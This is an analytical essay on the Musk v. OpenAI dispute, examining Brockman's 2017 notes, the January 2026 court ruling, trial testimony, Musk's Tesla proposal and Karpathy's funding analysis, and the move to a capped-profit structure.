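| "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" | This follows a friendly meeting in which Musk encouraged them to raise donations. | Shows a scruple about converting without him |

Altman's position had also softened since September. If Brockman and Sutskever weren't going to be happy with the nonprofit, he told them, "let's figure out the b-corp". He called his own views weakly held. Brockman concluded that a B-corp would have been their first choice but that they would take the nonprofit over Tesla, and he ranked their options:

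1. a B-corp with an appropriate control structure
2. a nonprofit with lots of funding
3. quitting to do their own thing

The second option depended on money they didn't have. Brockman estimated that they would need at most $150 million in 2018. Musk's old donations of $5 million a quarter would have covered about 13% of that, and Altman's "tens of millions" would have left a large gap. Musk told them at the meeting that donors would be scared off when they saw the eventual $10 billion bill. But he was "super supportive" of them trying, and offered to reduce his own title if that helped attract someone.

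The meaning of the "cannot say" passage depends on the order of events on 6 November. Fortune places it after a meeting at which Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which would make it Brockman's confession to a lie he had just told. In the text OpenAI published, the passage and a draft of what to say both come before the account of the meeting, which suggests he was deciding not to lie. The published order is better evidence than a news summary, and the wording fits it too, because "statement must be" sounds like preparation for a conversation.

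OpenAI's extract, though, omits something important just before Musk's side of the meeting, which begins with "he was like, ok". The missing lines probably contain what the others told him. The judge quoted a sentence from the same exhibit that would fit there, in which Brockman reported telling Musk that they wanted to achieve more as a nonprofit and "to fundraise there". This matches the cautious statement Brockman had drafted, which truthfully described what they would do next without promising anything about what they would do later.

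Musk's lawyers introduced these notes by claiming that his co-founders "secretly had other plans". OpenAI answers that the co-founders' preference for a B-corp was no secret, because they had shared it with Musk and his staff, and that "no one ever lied to Elon". The notes fit neither account completely, but they support OpenAI's on the question of a promise. Brockman didn't want to make a commitment because he saw that it would become a lie if they set up a B-corp three months later.

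The documents favour Musk on candour. To show that he knew about the founders' preference, OpenAI cites the October conversation with Zilis, but that was about a B-corp *with* Musk. In November Brockman wanted one "just without him", and he wrote that Musk would be right to call this dishonest. OpenAI admits that it privately considered removing Musk from the board that month. It didn't remove him, and the same entry records Sutskever's feeling that they "morally should not be kicking elon out". The founders declined to make a promise, and they also hid from Musk that they would rather go on without him.

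A later note is harder for OpenAI to explain. Days after the meeting, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". "Maybe" means he still hadn't decided, but he was clearly considering the idea while the team was officially trying to raise donations. OpenAI's January post doesn't mention this note.

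### The ruling of January 2026

OpenAI had asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss Musk's claims before trial. In its motion, OpenAI (2025) argued that the September 2017 statements were "at best, expressions of present feeling" and that those from Brockman had reached Musk second-hand through Zilis. It also argued that Musk couldn't have relied on them because he had cut off most of his funding a month earlier and didn't believe what he heard.

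She refused on 15 January 2026. At that stage a judge decides only whether a trial is needed, and must read the evidence in favour of the side resisting dismissal, here Musk. California law treats a promise as a false statement of fact if the speaker never meant to keep it. Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", she wrote in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled". She found that this didn't settle whether he had relied on the reassurances, since he kept paying until 2020.

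Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, said the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. That overstates the ruling, which only sent the dispute to a jury. Two of the judge's summaries also lean towards Musk. Her analysis drops the "if" from Brockman's sentence, which makes the commitment to the nonprofit read as an outright lie, although she quotes the full sentence earlier. She also wrote that Musk insisted throughout on a "philanthropic endeavor", a phrase he had used in September while describing a move away from the nonprofit form. The day after the ruling, OpenAI published longer notes of the September call and of 6 November.

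Musk dropped the fraud claims before the trial opened, so the jury never had to decide what Brockman had intended.

### What the witnesses said in court

The jurors still heard a lot about the notes. Molo used them to suggest that Brockman and Altman were looking for a way out of the nonprofit while assuring Musk that they would keep it. Brockman called the journal "very painful" and "deeply personal", but said "there's nothing in there I'm ashamed of", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

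Brockman's most useful answer was about the "morally bankrupt" line. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company’s For-Profit Pivot* reports that he said he had meant that converting without Musk would have served the mission, but that "it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror". This fits the entry fairly well, because he wrote that passage just after Musk encouraged them to keep raising donations, and it was about how they would be treating Musk.

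Zilis testified about the six weeks of talks and her work as a go-between. According to California Insider, she described the founders' later relations as a "weird half breakup", with the founders still meeting, Musk still donating and everyone intending to stay friendly. Those donations were presumably the rent, because the quarterly payments had stopped. Her description makes a clean break in September look unlikely. It also helps explain why Musk and the others were still discussing OpenAI's future that winter without having agreed on what the return to the nonprofit committed them to. Sutskever had sent the September email and was at the breakfast where Brockman recorded their preference for a B-corp, but he was not a defendant and had left OpenAI by the time of the trial.

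## The Tesla proposal, Karpathy's analysis and Musk's departure

By early November 2017 Musk was offering the founders Tesla as another source of money. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that he called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident, because the for-profit could never have raised enough, and then tried to convince the founders that merging into Tesla was the only path. According to OpenAI's 2024 timeline, the merged lab would have had a billion-dollar budget immediately, and that budget would have grown exponentially.

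Neither post includes a document that gives this budget. The closest match is in Brockman's notes of 6 November, where Musk says he could raise $1 billion for Tesla in a week.

### What Musk offered

The trial produced better evidence of the offer. Musk suggested bringing Altman, Brockman and Sutskever to Tesla to lead a new AI lab, giving Altman a seat on Tesla's board, or making OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary, according to the Financial Times' *Elon Musk tried to recruit Sam Altman for role at Tesla*. By early 2018 Zilis had laid out nine scenarios for reaching AGI, most centred on Tesla. In one, Altman would run Tesla's AI work, and in another, Tesla would hire Demis Hassabis away from DeepMind to run it.

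Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, texted Altman that Musk was still "very open" to having him on Tesla's board. He added that Musk would build a stronger AI team at Tesla regardless of how the OpenAI talks turned out. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* reports that Altman testified he saw "a lightweight threat in there". His reading was reasonable, because Musk told Zilis around the same time that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a successful force" if he focused on AI at Tesla.

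Musk said in a deposition that he had discussed a merger between Tesla and OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge.

The founders had several reasons to refuse. OpenAI says its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September that Tesla owed its shareholders a return, and on 6 November Sutskever said he didn't want to be "locked into" the company. Altman was milder that day. He suggested telling Musk that they would carry on with OpenAI but were fine with a separate effort inside Tesla, where he hoped Musk might get some hardware built. In February 2018 Zilis told Teller that the founders admired Musk but thought he "really hasn't done his homework" on AI.

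William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, took Zilis's testimony to mean that Musk would have gone along with a for-profit "provided he would get control", the Financial Times reported. That interpretation fits the offer to make OpenAI a Tesla subsidiary better than the offer to hire the three founders. A subsidiary would have put the charity's work inside a listed carmaker that Musk ran, which is hard to reconcile with his later complaint. Hiring the founders would have taken the nonprofit's leaders but left it a nonprofit.

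### The coin offering

In January 2018 OpenAI considered an initial coin offering (ICO), the sale of a new digital token to the public to raise money. Zilis later described it as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so the buyers would probably have been prepaying for computing power. OpenAI says it aimed to raise $10 billion and that the plan involved a for-profit subsidiary.

OpenAI also says that Musk agreed to the ICO in mid-January and told the founders they had solved their long-term funding problem. It hasn't published a message from him saying so. But Musk clearly knew about the plan, because Altman sent him a "heads up" about it on 21 January without explaining what it was. Altman wrote that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns" about possible unintended effects, and that he wanted to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day.

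Ten days later Musk told the founders that he had considered the ICO and would not support it, because it would result in "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. Brockman replied that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking". The first objections on record therefore came from OpenAI's own safety staff, and Musk's refusal ended a plan that the founders were already starting to doubt. If OpenAI's account of mid-January is right, Musk briefly accepted a for-profit arm four months after he had told the others to start their own company or stay a nonprofit.

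### The emails of 31 January

Andrej Karpathy, who started the next exchange, was one of OpenAI's first researchers. In early 2017, Musk asked OpenAI to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driving software, and Karpathy was among those who went. Musk, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, then hired him as director of Tesla Vision.

Musk testified that Karpathy was already leaving OpenAI. Brockman contradicted him, telling the jury that Musk had come to him with "an apology and a confession", Electrek reported. In a 2017 email, Musk wrote that the people at OpenAI were "gonna want to kill me" for the hire, but that he had no choice. The email fits Brockman's account better, since Musk would have had less to apologise for if Karpathy had already decided to leave.

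At 1:20 p.m. on 31 January 2018, Karpathy sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading deep learning conference. Google had 83 submissions. Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT came next, with 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure, since not every company prioritizes publishing, but offered it as "an interesting snapshot".

Musk took it much more seriously. Forty-two minutes later he forwarded it to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two options, greatly expanding OpenAI or greatly expanding Tesla's AI work, and thought they might need to do both at once. He said expanding OpenAI would take many more donations and "highly credible people" on its board, which he called very weak. He would become much more involved if they fixed things, but otherwise he would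 reduce his involvement to almost nothing and say so publicly.

Brockman answered at 10:56 that night, agreeing that they had to change course and arguing for a major expansion of OpenAI. Over three years it would build custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and the best software team, growing from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He wasn't impressed by the chart, because OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers. He preferred to count working systems, and named only two major demonstrations of the previous five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota program.

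Brockman also wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground", and that to keep it they must "try our best to remain a non-profit". This is one of the better documents for Musk, since Brockman wrote it to him directly, less than three months after concluding in his journal that he truly wanted a B-corp. But it isn't a promise, and in the same email Brockman told Musk that the people they were talking to had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Since a nonprofit can't sell shares, an attentive reader could see that OpenAI might need a for-profit entity to take those investments.

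### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Five minutes after writing to the founders, Musk had asked Karpathy what he thought made sense. The reply came at 11:54 p.m.

Karpathy began with DeepMind's costs. He put its 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, not counting computing, and guessed that they had since reached $500 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned around $20 billion in 2016, so it could pay for DeepMind with about 2.5% of its profit even if the lab earned nothing. Google also had several other AI groups and its own chips.

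He then argued that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, and that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He wrote that computing power would be necessary for AGI and might be sufficient. Anyone could quickly copy a published algorithm, but only a rich lab could run it at full size. So if OpenAI couldn't compete but kept publishing, it might be helping Google "for free".

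Karpathy considered two remedies:

- **A for-profit pivot.** This would probably attract a lot of investment and might bring in steadier revenue. But building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract from research, and investors might push the lab in the wrong direction.
- **Attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow".** Tesla already had the cars, with computers and an internet connection on board. OpenAI's researchers could speed up full self-driving, which he expected to work in about two to three years. Tesla would then sell many more vehicles, and the revenue would pay for AI research.

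He thought joining another large company, such as Apple or Amazon, would fail because of "incompatible company DNA". He could see nothing else that might reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

At 3:52 a.m. Musk forwarded Karpathy's analysis to Sutskever and Brockman. "Andrej is exactly right," he wrote. He called Tesla "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google" and said that even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small.

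### How the argument held up

Karpathy worked for Musk, and his team stood to gain OpenAI's researchers, which is a reason to check his conclusion. He explained his reasoning in enough detail to make that possible.

Karpathy's premises were sound. Brockman had estimated that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, less than a third of what Karpathy thought DeepMind was spending. Later events supported his point about computing power even more strongly. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 from 2018, according to OpenAI (2025) in its counterclaims against Musk. Karpathy was also right that labs quickly reuse published ideas, though OpenAI benefited from this too when it built the GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

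The case for Tesla was weaker, even in 2018. Tesla had never made a full-year profit, and the plan depended on self-driving cars arriving by about 2021, which didn't happen. OpenAI found the money elsewhere. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and, according to The Star's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026), another $10 billion in 2023. A large technology company did pay for the research without absorbing the lab, an arrangement Karpathy hadn't considered. He had correctly predicted that a for-profit would attract investors, but he underestimated how much they would invest.

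Musk didn't follow the plan either. He set up xAI as a separate company in 2023, and it later became part of SpaceX. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the two companies began exploring a merger only in October 2026.

### What OpenAI made of the emails

In its 2024 timeline, OpenAI says that in January 2018 Musk predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla". Musk's January email doesn't mention a merger, and the first path it names is expanding OpenAI with donations. He narrowed the choice to Tesla about fourteen hours later, on 1 February, after reading Karpathy's reply. He may well have said something stronger in conversation, since OpenAI says he had been urging a merger for months.

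OpenAI goes further in its 2025 counterclaims, asserting that Musk thought OpenAI was doomed without the Tesla move. It quotes the January email as proof, with an ellipsis where he named the two paths. It also describes his proposal as a "for-profit pivot" that would let OpenAI use "Tesla as its cash cow". Both phrases come from Karpathy's email, where they describe different options, and he used "for-profit pivot" for the one he advised against. Musk endorsed the email as a whole, so OpenAI is right that by 1 February he wanted the Tesla move, but the emails also show that he was still willing to consider a bigger, donor-funded OpenAI the day before.

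### The resignation

Musk said goodbye to the staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. By OpenAI's account, he told them to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year, and said he would do advanced AI research at Tesla, which he believed was the only organization that could get that much money. In its counterclaims, OpenAI calls the exit "noisy but relatively amicable". Altman testified that Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

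OpenAI (2018) publicly announced the departure that day in a post mostly about new donors. It said Musk would keep donating and advising, and that leaving the board would "eliminate a potential future conflict" as Tesla focused more on AI. This was true, but it left out the failed merger and Musk's view that OpenAI couldn't succeed. The conflict had also arguably already begun, because Musk had hired Karpathy away from OpenAI the year before.

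Musk also hadn't formally resigned. On 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was "still technically on the board" and gave him a one-line resignation to send to Altman, backdated to 20 February. In the same email she told him about three candidates Karpathy was recruiting and a possible announcement presenting a "full-stack AI lab". Musk was legally a director of OpenAI for at least 33 days after it announced that he was leaving to avoid a conflict, and during that time he was helping to build another lab.

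At trial Musk said he had left to concentrate on SpaceX and Tesla. OpenAI says he left because he couldn't have control and thought the lab would fail. Musk gave a fuller reason in an email to Gabe Newell, whose company makes Dota 2. He wrote that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could muster the resources to counter Google, and had decided to try through Tesla instead (The Verge, 2026). He wrote this before he had a lawsuit to win, and it agrees with both his emails from that winter and OpenAI's account of his farewell.

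Control probably mattered too. On 31 January Musk had complained that people overestimated his influence at OpenAI, and he wanted either much more involvement or almost none. But Electrek's conclusion that he left because he couldn't be in charge is too simple, because he consistently wrote about money.

### What Musk heard about the capped-profit company

Lopatto and Robertson reported that Musk asked Zilis to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI so that information would keep coming. Altman also wrote to Musk directly. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains most of what they sent.

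| Date | What Musk was sent | His response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2018 | Zilis: Altman is considering investments from four or five large companies, with returns capped at 50 times | None in the archive |
| 2 April 2018 | Altman: a draft of OpenAI's charter, which doesn't mention nonprofit status | "Sounds fine" |
| 23 April 2018 | Zilis: OpenAI will sell "equity that has a fixed maximum return" through an unusual subsidiary, starting within four to six weeks | None in the archive |
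| August 2018 | Altman: a four-page term sheet for the for-profit | Testified that he didn't read all of it |
| 17 December 2018 | Altman: a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft is in progress, and an offer to talk about fundraising | "Sounds good" |
| 6 March 2019 | Altman: a draft announcement of the capped-profit company | Asked on 11 March for a statement that he had no financial interest in it |

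The term sheet that Reuters dated to 31 August 2017 was almost certainly from 2018. Lopatto and Robertson put it in 2018, and OpenAI formed the new company, OpenAI L.P., on 19 September of that year. In August 2017 the founders were still discussing a company in which Musk would hold the most power, and nobody in the published emails mentioned a cap on returns until March 2018.

At trial, Savitt pressed Musk on whether he had read the term sheet. Musk said that he "did not read the fine print", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. But Zilis had already told him in two short emails that OpenAI planned to sell equity with capped returns through a subsidiary, so he didn't need the fine print to know that a for-profit was coming.

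On 26 December 2018 Musk wrote to the founders that, without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The email reads more like a prediction of failure than an instruction, and he ended by saying he hoped he was wrong, but OpenAI's timeline presents it as Musk telling OpenAI to raise billions. He didn't say where the money should come from, though he had told Brockman a year earlier that donors would never give that much.

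Altman's draft of March 2019 described a structure in which the nonprofit's board would control the new company. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, twice the cap that Zilis had mentioned, and any returns above 100 times would go to the nonprofit. Altman added that he was discussing a further "multi-billion dollar investment" and wanted Musk's advice.

Musk sent his request about his financial interest five days after the draft, with a Bloomberg article about the launch, so he was reacting to the news coverage. In its timeline, OpenAI instead describes the request as his only feedback on the draft. Musk did not object to the company in the request. OpenAI says he also turned down an offer of shares, and Zilis confirmed this to Altman in a 2022 text.

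Musk told the jury that he had no problem with a nonprofit having a capped for-profit arm. His lawyer pointed to a line in Altman's March 2019 email saying investors understood they should never expect a profit, which would have reassured anyone worried about an investor takeover. This explains Musk's silence fairly well. It also means that creating the for-profit can't itself have been the betrayal. Ortutay reported that Musk said he felt betrayed much later, in late 2022.
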